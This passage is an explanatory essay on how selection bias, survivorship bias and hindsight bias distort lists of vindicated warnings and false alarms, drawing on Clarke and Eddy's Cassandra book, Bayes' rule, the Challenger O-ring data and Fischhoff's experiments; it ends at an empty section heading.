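# Hindsight and selection bias in lists of vindicated warnings

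## What are lists of vindicated warnings used to prove?

A warning is a public or recorded statement, made before anyone knows the outcome, that a named harm may happen. It is vindicated if the harm happens within the time and on the scale that the warner stated or implied. It is a false alarm if the harm does not happen and preventive action does not explain why. People who argue about a new danger often cite the past warnings that suit their case. Writers who want readers to take the danger seriously list people who warned of a disaster, were ignored and proved right, while those who want readers to dismiss it list warnings of harms that never happened.

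The best-known list of vindicated warnings is the book *Warnings: Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* (2017) by Richard A. Clarke and R. P. Eddy, who both served on the staff of the US National Security Council. In Greek myth, Cassandra was a Trojan princess who foresaw the fall of Troy but was fated by the god Apollo never to be believed. Clarke and Eddy use her name for experts who see a disaster coming before their colleagues do but fail to persuade the people in charge to act. Clarke arguably fits this description himself. He ran US counter-terrorism policy in 2001, and he recalled on the podcast The Jordan Harbinger Show that, four days into the Bush administration's term, he asked it for an urgent cabinet meeting about the terrorist threat. The meeting took place on 4 September, a week before the attacks on New York and Washington.

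The first half of *Warnings* covers seven past disasters, which the table of contents on Barnes & Noble's page lists as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, Hurricane Katrina, the rise of the Islamic State (ISIS), the Fukushima nuclear disaster, Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme, a mine disaster and the recession of 2008. The book identifies a Cassandra for each. Charlie Allen, the US National Intelligence Officer for Warning, noticed unusual Iraqi troop movements in July 1990 and warned the president of war. CIA colleagues objected that no Arab nation had ever invaded another, Clarke told Harbinger. In *Cultivating Cassandras*, an essay in The Penn Gazette, Clarke describes how Ivor van Heerden of Louisiana State University modelled storm surges around New Orleans and concluded that the levees could not withstand a hurricane as powerful as Katrina later was. Harry Markopolos, a quantitative analyst, went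 to the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), six times with formulas and charts to show that Madoff was running a fraud.

Clarke and Eddy found such people by starting from the disasters. Clarke told Big Think, a website that publishes expert talks, that an investigation usually follows a great catastrophe. He said the investigation "almost always revealed" an expert who had seen the event coming and been contradicted by other experts.

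The second half of the book covers seven living warners, whose subjects are artificial intelligence, pandemics, sea-level rise, nuclear winter, networked devices, asteroid impacts and gene editing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the warner on AI, holds that a machine more intelligent than people would threaten human survival unless its makers build the right ethics into it from the start. In a commentary for the technology news site GeekWire, Clarke and Eddy began with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after specialists had warned about its o-ring seals, then asked whether Yudkowsky was a modern Cassandra but did not answer. Clarke was bolder in his Penn Gazette essay, where he wrote that the case studies of possible future disasters suggest that society is failing to act on the advice of experts who are "very likely to be right". He concluded that the White House should have a National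 Warning Office to look for disasters that no part of government is addressing.

### The Cassandra Coefficient

The Cassandra of myth is never wrong, so calling someone a Cassandra already grants that the warning is true. Clarke and Eddy propose the Cassandra Coefficient as a way to recognise one before the disaster. It has four components: the warning, the decision makers who must react to it, the warner, and the critics. Joshua Sinai explained in The Washington Times' review of *Warnings* (2017) that these components cover 24 factors, and that the user rates each component high, medium, low or absent. The coefficient is not a computed number, and Clarke and Eddy rely on an analyst's subjective judgement of the factors, as Garber (2017) noted in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, a review in the defence journal PRISM.

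Clarke went through the components in a second talk for Big Think. A warning is hard to accept if nothing like the event has happened before, if the subject is complex, or if a response would require enormous change. Decision makers may have an agenda of their own, may lack the training to follow the evidence, or may share responsibility so widely that nobody can act. Clarke considers the warner the most important component. The warner should be a recognised expert who works from data and feels a personal duty to speak, and has typically never predicted a disaster before. The analyst also checks whether critics find fault with the data or reject the warning out of hand, and whether anyone pays them to do so.

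Sinai describes the coefficient as a gauge of whether decision makers will accept a warning, while Clarke told Big Think that it helps to tell "who's right and who's Chicken Little", the folk-tale hen who thinks the sky is falling. These are different things, and many of the factors bear only on acceptance. A busy president with other priorities will turn away a mistaken expert as readily as a correct one, so those priorities don't show whether the danger is real. Harbinger noticed this difficulty when he interviewed Clarke, who had criticised the Trump administration for barring travellers from six countries whose nationals, he said, had never committed a terrorist attack in the United States. Harbinger asked whether that objection was itself an example of the "first occurrence" bias that Clarke had just described. Clarke granted the point and said that the next step was to ask for the data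 and the risk analysis.

That answer relies on evidence, and Clarke gives a test for it. According to MIT News' report *Why we should welcome warnings*, he told an audience at the university that Cassandras give their data to other experts and invite them to prove it wrong, and that the others cannot. The test is reasonable for errors in the data but weaker when the dispute is about what follows from the data. Clarke's own example is James Hansen, the climate scientist who expects the sea to rise faster and higher than UN projections. Other experts told Clarke and Eddy that Hansen was making leaps of faith beyond what the scientific method allows. Clarke classes this as "scientific reticence", one of the 24 factors, so an objection to the inference can be counted as another sign of a Cassandra.

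Clarke told Harbinger that he and Eddy had applied the coefficient to the seven past cases, where they already knew the warners were right, and that it worked "pretty well". They had derived the coefficient from those same cases. Clarke and Eddy concede in the book, in a passage that Control Global quotes, that "We are right to discount most soothsayers". But the investor who blogs as Bayesian Investor found only a little in the book about failed warnings such as the Y2K alarm over computers in the year 2000, and could not tell how far its advice would help anyone avoid similar mistakes.

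Bayesian Investor's review also applies the coefficient to the Madoff case, sorting all 24 factors by whether they would have supported the warnings. Ten would have, including Markopolos's technical expertise and his reliance on data. Eight clearly would not have, and six were unclear but probably would not have. By component, the warner scored high, the decision makers moderate, and the warning and the critics both low. Bayesian Investor concluded that following the book's advice would have meant giving warnings about Madoff "somewhat low priority".

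This is one reader's scoring, and the reviewer expected Clarke and Eddy to dispute parts of it. But the reviewer knew that Madoff was guilty, which should have made a high score easier to reach, and the Madoff case is one of the seven the coefficient is based on. Bayesian Investor then began applying the coefficient to other warnings, including those about al-Qaeda in the late 1990s, the exhaustion of internet addresses and the dangers of dihydrogen monoxide (a joke name for water), and got "maybe" each time.

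Bayesian Investor also questions the chapter on 2008, whose Cassandra predicted the near-collapse of the bank Citigroup. Thousands of similarly competent people warn that something is wrong with a particular company, the reviewer writes, and their correct warnings look too much like their mistaken ones to be useful. On Fukushima, the reviewer notes that officials believed at least one person who said Japan's tsunami precautions were inadequate, and a nuclear site had adequate protection as a result. Clarke and Eddy say little about why he succeeded, only hinting that he was more confident or louder.

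### False alarms and threat inflation

Other books collect warnings that proved wrong. Dan Gardner's *Future Babble* is about experts whose predictions failed. According to Publishers Weekly's review, one of his main targets is the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted mass famines in *The Population Bomb* (1968). Gardner counters that calorie intake has grown worldwide. In arguments about new inventions, writers who list failed warnings usually choose fears about older inventions: that writing would ruin the memory (a worry that Plato has Socrates relate in the *Phaedrus*), that railway travel would damage passengers' health, or that comic books would make children delinquent. These fears seem quaint today, and the writers suggest that the current fear will one day seem quaint too.

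Writers on both sides also use fables. In a column on Y2K, the environmental scientist Donella Meadows contrasted the boy who cried wolf with Chicken Little and noted that the boy's story had a real wolf. For people who do not worry, she drew the moral that one wrong warning does not make the next one wrong. But a fable's author decides in advance whether the danger is real, while people who hear an actual warning have to judge that for themselves.

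Many people who list false alarms are accusing the warners of threat inflation, which means exaggerating a danger for gain, such as money, attention, a larger budget or support for a war. Bayesian Investor says that many of the people who warn about companies want attention or hope to move the market. Clarke makes a political version of the accusation in his account to Harbinger. He says that Colin Powell, then secretary of state, questioned CIA analysts line by line before presenting the case against Iraq to the United Nations. According to Clarke, Powell accepted a claim about biological weapons because it came from German intelligence, and never learned that its source had ties to an exile leader who wanted the United States to go to war.

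People use lists of vindicated warnings to answer the charge of exaggeration. Robert Ford, the US ambassador to Syria, predicted that a terrorist organisation would come to hold territory and large cities. Clarke told Big Think that officials in Washington thought Ford was exaggerating, but ISIS then did what he had predicted. (Sinai doubts the book's claim that Ford's remedy, arming the Syrian opposition, would have stopped ISIS.) If people accused of exaggerating have turned out to be right, the accusation alone cannot settle whether a warning is true. Clarke adds that his Cassandras all said they hoped to be wrong, which suggests they were sincere, though sincere people can still be mistaken.

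### The two arguments and the missing figures

Set out in steps, the argument from vindicated warnings runs as follows.

1. Before many past disasters, an expert with data gave a warning that decision makers dismissed.
2. Today's warners resemble those experts.
3. Therefore today's warnings are probably true.

The argument from false alarms has the same form.

1. Many past warnings about new technology named a harm that never came.
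2. Today's warnings resemble those warnings.
3. Therefore today's warnings are probably false.

Each of these arguments assumes, usually without saying so, that most warnings of the same kind turned out as the listed ones did. A list cannot establish this, however long it is, because it leaves out the warnings that turned out differently, which are needed to work out the proportion. A single case can still support a weaker conclusion by refuting a universal claim, such as that dismissed experts are always wrong or that distinguished scientists never raise false alarms.

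An invented example shows what the stronger conclusions require. Of 1,000 comparable dams, ten failed. Engineers had warned about nine of those ten and about 99 of the 990 that held.

| | The harm came | The harm did not come |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody warned** | Vindicated warnings: 9 | False alarms: 99 |
| **Nobody warned** | Unwarned disasters: 1 | Quiet cases: 891 |

The table assumes that every case is complete and that nobody repaired a dam because of a warning. In real records, some warnings could still come true, and others may have prevented the harm they predicted. The table gives four rates.

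| Rate | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How often the harm occurs among all cases, with or without a warning | 10 of 1,000, or 1% |
| Hit rate | The share of disasters that came after a warning | 9 of 10, or 90% |
| False alarm rate | The share of harmless cases about which somebody warned | 99 of 990, or 10% |
| Predictive value | The share of warnings that the harm followed | 9 of 108, or about 8% |

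The engineers' warnings are useful, because a dam with a warning is about eight times as likely to fail as a dam picked at random, but most of the warnings are false alarms. A forecaster can also get a high hit rate simply by issuing many warnings. Ralph Gonzalez, a reader who commented on Clarke's essay in The Penn Gazette, imagined starting a blog for every major city and forecasting an extreme economic downturn in each. He would be right about a few cities. His hit rate and false alarm rate would both be 100%, and the predictive value of his warnings would equal the base rate, so a reader would learn nothing from them.

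In the dam example, a book of the nine vindicated warnings and a book of the 99 false alarms could both be entirely accurate. Clarke's remark that investigations almost always find somebody who had warned is about the hit rate, which is 90% in the example, but his statement that today's warners are very likely to be right is about predictive value, which is 8%.

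## What goes wrong when false alarms are left out?

A person who has to respond to a warning needs the predictive value, the share of warnings that prove correct. A list of forewarned disasters can give at most the hit rate, the share of disasters that somebody foresaw, and only if its compiler checked every disaster of a certain kind. Somebody foresaw each of Clarke and Eddy's seven disasters. Their list omits unwarned disasters as well as false alarms, so a reader cannot work out even the hit rate from it.

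### From the hit rate to the predictive value

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, connects the two rates. Let D stand for "the hazard becomes a disaster" and W for "somebody warned about it". There are two ways to write the probability that both are true:

P(D and W) = P(D | W) × P(W) = P(W | D) × P(D)

Dividing by P(W) gives P(D | W), the predictive value. Every warning concerns either a hazard that becomes a disaster or one that does not, so P(W) is the sum of those two parts. The result is:

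predictive value = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ (hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

A complete study of disasters gives the hit rate. It leaves out hazards that never became disasters, which are needed to calculate both the base rate and the false alarm rate.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 possible hazards become disasters, and somebody warned about 90 of those 100. The base rate is 1% and the hit rate is 90%, as with the dams. The table compares two worlds that differ only in the number of false alarms.

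| | Many false alarms | Few false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Vindicated warnings | 90 | 90 |
| Unwarned disasters | 10 | 10 |
| False alarms | 990 | 10 |
| Quiet cases | 8,910 | 9,890 |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 0.1% |
| Predictive value | 90 of 1,080, or 8.3% | 90 of 100, or 90% |

The formula gives 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.099), or 8.3%, with many false alarms and 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.001), or 90%, with few. A thorough and honest writer would compile the same list of 90 vindicated warnings in either world, so a reader couldn't tell from the list which world it came from.

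When disasters are this rare, the predictive value depends much more on the false alarms than on the hits. In the world with 990 false alarms, a perfect hit rate would raise the predictive value only from 8.3% to 9.2%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to about 15%.

A list of only false alarms is no better than a list of only vindicated warnings. A sceptic can find ten false alarms whether 90% of warnings came true or only 8.3% did. The ten would be all of the false alarms in the first case and about 1% of them in the second.

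The difference affects whether a precaution is worth taking. A precaution that would prevent the harm entirely pays for itself on average if the predictive value multiplied by the loss is greater than the cost. At a predictive value of 8.3%, the loss has to be more than 12 times the cost, while at 90% it only has to be about 1.1 times the cost. An 8% chance of harm can justify heavy spending if the loss would be large enough, but the hit rate alone is not enough to calculate this.

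Designers of warning systems face the same trade-off when they decide how much evidence should trigger an alarm. A lower threshold catches more disasters but produces more false alarms. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, a paper published by the US National Academies, offers a framework for finding the best threshold. Someone who studies only missed disasters will tend to want a lower threshold, because those cases don't show the harm done by the extra false alarms.

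In a study of military intelligence, *The Intelligence of Stupidity*, Chan (1979) argued that retrospective case studies of failed strategic warnings contain important biases, and that readers should be cautious about explanations produced after the event. Reformers had concluded from past surprises that the intelligence community should be more pluralistic, but Chan doubted this would help and thought it might make the problems worse. On the arithmetic above, more agencies issuing warnings could raise the hit rate and still lower the predictive value.

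### Selection on the outcome

Selection on the outcome means choosing cases because of how they ended, then drawing conclusions about what led to that ending. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, explains this error in political research. In one example, an investigator wants to know why countries A and B grew faster than countries C to G. Studying only A and B shows what those two have in common, which is "only half the information needed". If C to G have the same traits, the traits do not explain the growth. Clarke and Eddy's book likewise studies Cassandras but leaves out the dismissed experts who were mistaken.

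Several scholars noticed that Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew fast in periods when their governments kept tight control over labour, and concluded that repressing or co-opting workers helps an economy to grow. Geddes tested this claim by scoring developing countries from 1, where unions were free and struck reasonably often, to 4, where the government banned or completely controlled unions, strikes never happened, or violence against workers was very severe, and comparing the scores with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982. In the full sample, differences in repression accounted for only about 7% of the variation in growth, and more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly on average. Geddes did not claim to have disproved the theory, since a test that allowed for other influences might still find an effect. But slow-growing countries repressed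 labour as often as fast-growing ones did, which nobody could have discovered by studying only the successes.

A researcher can also make this error without deliberately choosing cases by their outcome. When Geddes looked only at East Asia, repression seemed to account for 56% of the variation in growth. But East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2% a year in that period, against 1.0% in Africa, so choosing the region largely meant choosing high growth. Compiling warnings from official inquiries has a similar effect, because governments usually hold inquiries after disasters.

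Another of Geddes's tests is even closer to counting warnings. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had argued, mainly from the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions, that foreign military threats help to set off revolutions in countries with a powerful, economically independent upper class and self-governing peasant villages. Skocpol checked other steps in her argument against contrasting cases, but not this one. Geddes therefore looked at Latin American countries with the same social structure and found eight defeats in war that had led to invasion or lost territory. Only one of them, Bolivia's in 1935, was followed by a revolution within 20 years (in 1952), so defeat had a predictive value of one in eight as a warning sign. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without any such defeat. Geddes had not drawn the countries at random, and she presents the result as a reason for doubt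 rather than a refutation.

The date when a record ends can mislead in the same way. Albert Hirschman argued from the history of Chile that inflation would come under control once the groups competing for income realised the contest was futile. His figures stopped in 1961, after inflation had fallen from 33% in each of two years to 5% and 10% in the next two. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign that anyone had learned that the contest was futile. In 1961, a warning of more high inflation in Chile could easily have looked like a false alarm.

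Selection bias matters even to someone who only wants to explain one disaster. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, considers why it should concern even researchers who do not care how far their findings generalise. Any explanation of a single case implies a comparison. If officials ignored a warning because the warner was too quiet, they would be expected to listen to a louder one, and checking this requires a case where officials did listen, such as the Japanese nuclear site.

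### The Challenger data

In the labour example, selecting cases by their outcome produced a connection that was absent from the full record. Such selection can also hide a real connection, as it did with the evidence about the space shuttle Challenger.

On 27 January 1986, the night before the Challenger launch, people at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, held a three-hour teleconference about the forecast temperature of 31°F, just below freezing. The rubber O-rings that sealed the rockets' joints had never been colder than 53°F at a launch. *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989), whose introduction Cherry reprints in the statistics handout *Challenger*, describes the data that the participants discussed. A plot showed the seven flights on which heat had affected O-rings in the field joints, which connect the segments of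 the rocket. The points formed a U, with three affected rings on the coldest flight (53°F), two on the warmest (75°F) and one on each of the five in between. The participants concluded that past flights gave no evidence of a temperature effect. They had left out the flights without damage because they thought those flights contributed no information about temperature.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident put the missing flights back.

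| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage | Share with damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 | 15% |

Among the damaged flights, four were cold and three were warm, which looks like no pattern. The contrast appears only when the 17 warm flights without damage are included. Cherry wonders what would have happened if the flight at 75°F had damaged one ring instead of two. The points for the damaged flights would then have sloped downwards as the temperature rose, and the participants might have reached the right answer from the damaged flights alone.

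The full record shows a relation between cold and damage but does not prove what caused the damage. NASA and Thiokol had also been raising the air pressure they used to test the seals for leaks before launch. According to the Presidential Commission, the share of flights with O-ring problems in a different joint, at the rocket's nozzle, rose from 12% to 56% after the first increase and to 88% after the second.

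Sources also disagree somewhat about what the participants could have known. Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of data, blamed the engineers for not plotting all the flights. The Online Ethics Center's *Representation and Misrepresentation*, a lecture on his criticism, argues that they could not have done so, because nobody had routinely collected O-ring temperatures and the engineers' requests for the data had gone unanswered. Their charts gave temperatures for only two past flights, at 53°F and 75°F. This is hard to reconcile with the account by Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, in which the discussion included a plot of seven flights.

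According to the lecture, the engineers who opposed the launch based their argument on how the seal worked. They mainly feared that a cold, stiff O-ring would not close the joint in time and that hot gas would blow past it. After the flight at 53°F, they had found coal-black grease behind the first O-ring, along arcs of 80 and 110 degrees on two joints. After the flight at 75°F, the grease was light grey and the arc was only 30 to 40 degrees. They had also pressed an O-ring between two metal plates and then moved the plates apart to imitate what a launch does to the joint. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. Four ground firings of the rocket at 47°F to 50°F were evidence against their fear, because the seals held.

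Geddes writes that researchers can use a sample selected on the outcome to explain only differences among the selected cases. The engineers stayed within this limit when they compared black grease with grey, although the comparison involved only two flights. The plate test avoided the problem because the engineers chose the temperature before seeing the result.

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley later used the record of earlier flights to estimate that a launch at 31°F had at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates to 22 degrees below the coldest previous flight. Still, it suggests that a warning can be well founded, and important enough to stop a launch, even when the harm probably won't happen.

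### Survivorship bias

Challenger is also on many lists of vindicated warnings. According to the Presidential Commission, Thiokol's first written recommendation was not to launch below 53°F. Six months earlier, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had written to a vice president that the company risked losing a flight unless it set up a team to solve the O-ring problem. The public knows about his memorandum because the shuttle exploded and a commission went through the records. If Thiokol had redesigned the joint in time, the memorandum would probably have stayed in the company's files, along with any others its engineers had written about parts that never failed.

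Survivorship bias is the error of studying only the cases that remain visible after a filter has removed the others. Unlike selection on the outcome, where the investigator chooses the cases, survivorship bias arises when cases disappear before the investigator starts work, because people forgot them, discarded the files or had little interest in them. Even an investigator who takes every available case, whatever its outcome, can therefore get the wrong answer.

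Suppose 90 warnings came true and 990 were false alarms, and that all 90 vindicated warnings stay on record but only one in a hundred false alarms does. A careful researcher who gathers every surviving warning will find 90 that came true and about ten that did not, and will report a predictive value of 90% when the true figure is 8.3%.

Investigators can correct selection on the outcome by adding the cases they left out, if someone recorded them. To avoid survivorship bias, they need a record made before the outcomes were known. The O-ring evidence may have suffered from both errors. The participants ignored the undamaged flights, and if the Online Ethics Center is right, they didn't have the temperatures for most flights anyway.

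Selection can also favour false alarms. People enjoy retelling the absurd ones, such as the fear that railway travel would ruin passengers' health, but there is little to tell about a warning that led to a quiet repair.

### Examples that somebody searched for

Lists of mistaken experts raise the same questions. Some writers on AI risk cite scientists who dismissed a new technology shortly before it arrived. In *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020), Michael Aird examined four such cases, about nuclear energy and flight, that the philosopher Toby Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky had used. Aird questions the accuracy of the stories, but he also asks what they would prove if they were all accurate.

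Four cases is a small sample, but Aird does not consider that the main problem. A commenter on his post borrowed an example from Hubbard's book *How to Measure Anything*, in which someone who has no idea what a jelly baby weighs learns a lot by weighing one at random from the packet. Aird agreed but thought it mattered more whether the sample was representative. A jelly baby picked for its size would be a poor guide to the rest.

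Aird guesses that Ord and Yudkowsky either went looking for failed forecasts, knew of some from earlier searches with a similar purpose, or remembered many forecasts and mentioned the ones that suited their point. In each case, people who wanted examples of expert error found four. Aird argues that this is almost as likely if experts' forecasts are right 99% of the time as if they are right 1% of the time, so the examples are weak evidence of how accurate experts are. He would think differently if the first four forecasts drawn at random had all been wrong.

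If experts are right 99% of the time, four forecasts drawn at random will all be wrong once in 100 million tries. If experts are right 1% of the time, all four will be wrong about 96% of the time. Four random failures would therefore be overwhelming evidence against the experts. But if somebody searches 1,000 independent forecasts and can spot every failure, they have about a 99% chance of finding at least four even when experts are right 99% of the time, and are practically certain to find four when experts are right 1% of the time. As Aird says, finding four failures this way barely helps to tell which accuracy rate is correct.

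But his argument depends on the number of forecasts available to search. With only 100 forecasts, experts who are right 99% of the time have about a 2% chance of making four or more mistakes. Finding four would then be good evidence that the experts are less reliable than that, even though somebody had gone looking for them.

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in a comment on Aird's post that a few examples can be informative when they come from a small population. If there have been only 100 important technological advances, and two of them, nuclear weapons and aeroplanes, took almost the whole world by surprise, he concluded that there is at least a 2% chance that another important advance will do the same. He thought both might belong among the 20 most important, which would raise the minimum to 10%, but admitted that he had no principled way of judging importance. Aird called this a good point and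 said he would have included it had he thought of it. He added that it applies to the most important technologies, whereas Ord and Yudkowsky sometimes seem to be discussing technology forecasts in general.

Kokotajlo is right that two genuine cases in a population of 100 mean a frequency of at least 2%, however selectively somebody searched for them. The weak point is the choice of population, because somebody has to settle which 100 advances count before asking which were surprising, and people may remember an invention as important partly because it shocked them. Using the past frequency as the chance for the next technology also assumes that the next one is like the others. And the true figure can be far above the minimum, since 100 advances with two known surprises could also include 60 surprises that nobody has looked for.

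Kokotajlo also proposed a less biased source of cases, a project by the research group AI Impacts that selected technological advances by how sharply they broke with earlier trends. He recognised that the sharpness of the break might still be correlated with how much an advance surprised experts. If so, the project would have a milder version of the fault that Geddes found in choosing countries by region.

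### What a selected list can establish

One genuine case proves that something can happen. Aird accepts that his four cases, if sound, are very strong evidence that a technology may arrive even though experts have called it impossible or remote. They should change the mind of anyone who assumed the experts were almost certainly right, and he suspects many people assume this.

A list can also set a minimum frequency if somebody knows the total number of disasters or warnings. This works better for the hit rate than for the predictive value, because large disasters are easier to count than warnings. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 disasters in recent decades were comparable to the seven in Clarke and Eddy's book. The hit rate would be at least seven in 50, or 14%. The minimum predictive value would be seven divided by the number of warnings that similar experts had given. If they had given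 7,000, the minimum would be 0.1%, which is too low to help anyone decide what to do.

False alarms instead set a maximum on the predictive value of warnings. If a sceptic could show that 990 warnings had failed and that only 100 disasters had occurred among the same hazards, the predictive value could be no higher than 9.2%. The sceptic would need a separate count of the disasters, because a list of false alarms does not include one.

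Selected cases are most useful for finding mechanisms. Geddes considers studies of them ideal for working out in detail how something happens, and for suggesting possible causes that researchers can then test on a wider sample. Researchers could test the factors in Clarke and Eddy's coefficient this way, by looking for them in cases where the warning was mistaken or where officials listened. A factor that is equally common in those cases does not help identify the true warnings. At Thiokol, the damage on a single cold flight made Boisjoly suspect the temperature, and the engineers could then test his suspicion on a bench without risking another shuttle.

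## How does knowing the outcome change our view of a past warning?

Even readers with a complete record of warnings would know how each case ended, and that knowledge can mislead them. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an event was after learning that it happened, so a vindicated warning looks clearer than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision maker knew at the time, so the officials who rejected the warning look worse.

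### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested hindsight bias with a war that his participants were unlikely to know about. He published the results in 1975, and a medical journal reprinted them in 2003 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students read about 150 words on the war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in 1814. Some details favoured each side. The Gurkhas numbered only about 12,000, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raiding tactics. The British officers learned caution only after several defeats.

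Fischhoff randomly assigned the students to five groups of 20. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four also read a sentence presenting a different one of four possible outcomes as the true one. The British had actually won, so three of these groups read a false ending. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, based on the passage.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff gave other students an ending but asked them to answer as if they did not know it. For each experiment, the table gives the rounded average probability of each outcome and includes a comparison group that read no ending.

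| Outcome | Experiment 1: no ending | Experiment 1: read this ending | Experiment 2: no ending | Experiment 2: read this ending, asked to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% | 29% | 30% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% | 24% | 22% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32% | 48% | 35% | 32% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% | 12% | 21% |

In the first experiment, every ending seemed more probable to the students who had read it, by 15 to 23 percentage points. Fischhoff also used a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases. Across all the cases and groups he made 24 such comparisons, and the probability rose in every one, by 10.8 points on average. The effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely beforehand, as most disasters do. Only 2.1% of the students who read an ending treated it as inevitable by giving it a probability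 of 100%.

When Fischhoff asked students to ignore the outcome they had been told, the probability they gave it still rose by an average of 9.2 points across all four cases. The average rise was only about one point for the war, where students rated two of the four outcomes slightly less probable, compared with about 12 points for the other three cases. Fischhoff attributed the weak result to sampling error, which is plausible with only 15 to 20 students in each group. Still, the war is the best-known of his cases, and it is poor evidence that people cannot set an outcome aside.

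A third experiment is closer to what people do when they judge officials who ignored a warning. Fischhoff gave students an ending and asked them to guess how other students, who had not read it, had answered. On average, they guessed 8.7 points higher for the outcome they knew about than students who made the same guess without an ending.

### How large is the effect?

Researchers often express the size of an effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. Chen, Feldman and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, closely repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 participants and found an average *d* of 0.60, according to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. They also repeated a related experiment on how people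 judge scientific results, with 608 participants, and found a *d* of 0.40.

In a preprint titled *Hindsight Bias*, a Brazilian team (Seda et al., 2025) repeated the same Fischhoff experiment with 431 participants but found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who did not. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was only *d* = 0.12. FORRT lists another failed replication, from 2024, but it may belong to the same project, since it also combined Fischhoff's design with measures of depressive symptoms.

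Two reviews of the wider literature found a modest effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average *d* of 0.39. If the answers follow a bell curve, this means the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who do not. The effect was smaller for real events and case histories than for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.35. It estimated that the bias would change the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome.

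Based on these figures, hindsight seems to shift people's judgements moderately rather than make everyone think a disaster was obvious. The shift matters most when a judgement is already close.

### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

Fischhoff's endings also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated each statement in the passage from 1 to 7 for its relevance to the outcome. The statement that British officers had learned caution after their defeats scored 5.8 among students who read that the British had won, 4.1 among those who read that the Gurkhas had won, and 4.3 among those who read no ending.

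Roberta Wohlstetter had described the same change in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), her history of the intelligence available to the United States before Japan attacked its fleet in Hawaii in December 1941. She called the evidence that pointed to the attack "signals" and the irrelevant or misleading evidence around it "noise". In a passage that Fischhoff quotes, she wrote that "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear", but that before the event it is obscure and has conflicting meanings. In his introduction to *Hindsight bias*, part of a later collection of his papers, Fischhoff says that her book strongly influenced him. He credits her with showing how hindsight led people to blame the naval commander, Husband Kimmel, for missing signals that the noise had hidden.

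Suppose an intelligence office has 200 equally credible reports, ten for each of 20 possible targets, so no target stands out. After an attack, an investigator can pull out the ten reports that named the right target, and they will read like ten warnings that somebody ignored. The investigator no longer has any reason to read the other 190, although they made the decision hard. Fischhoff compares looking back from an outcome to solving a maze backwards, which hides the places where someone starting at the entrance might have got lost.

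Wohlstetter concluded that uncertainty of this kind is unavoidable and that plans have to work despite it. Clarke and Eddy draw a different lesson, that officials should get better at identifying the right expert. The two lessons are compatible, but Wohlstetter's account suggests that the right expert is much easier to identify after the disaster.

### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, a review of the research, divide the bias into three beliefs:

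- **Memory distortion** ("I said it would happen") is misremembering one's own earlier judgement.
- **Inevitability** ("It had to happen") is the belief that events could not have turned out differently.
- **Foreseeability** ("I knew it would happen") is the belief that one could have predicted the event oneself.

Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth used President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union to show that people misremember their own predictions. Before the trips, they asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their answers. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

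An outcome feels inevitable mainly because we have a good explanation for it. Roese and Vohs report that hindsight bias grows as the explanation gets better, and that a surprising outcome increases the bias only if people find an explanation that resolves the surprise. They add that people tend to settle on the first explanation that comes to mind, which often involves the actions of individuals. A chapter about an expert who had the data, warned the authorities and failed to persuade them offers this kind of explanation. Such a chapter may well be accurate, but it makes the disaster seem more predictable than a chapter about 200 conflicting reports would.

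People's judgments of how foreseeable an event was depend partly on their role in it. Those who felt in control of a situation that went badly tend to say that they could never have seen it coming, which protects them from blame, while bystanders tend to say that they knew all along. After a disaster, officials may therefore understate how foreseeable it was and the public may overstate it, so an inquiry cannot accept either account without checking it. Roese and Vohs caution that the evidence for separating the three beliefs is still sparse.

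### Judging the decision by its result

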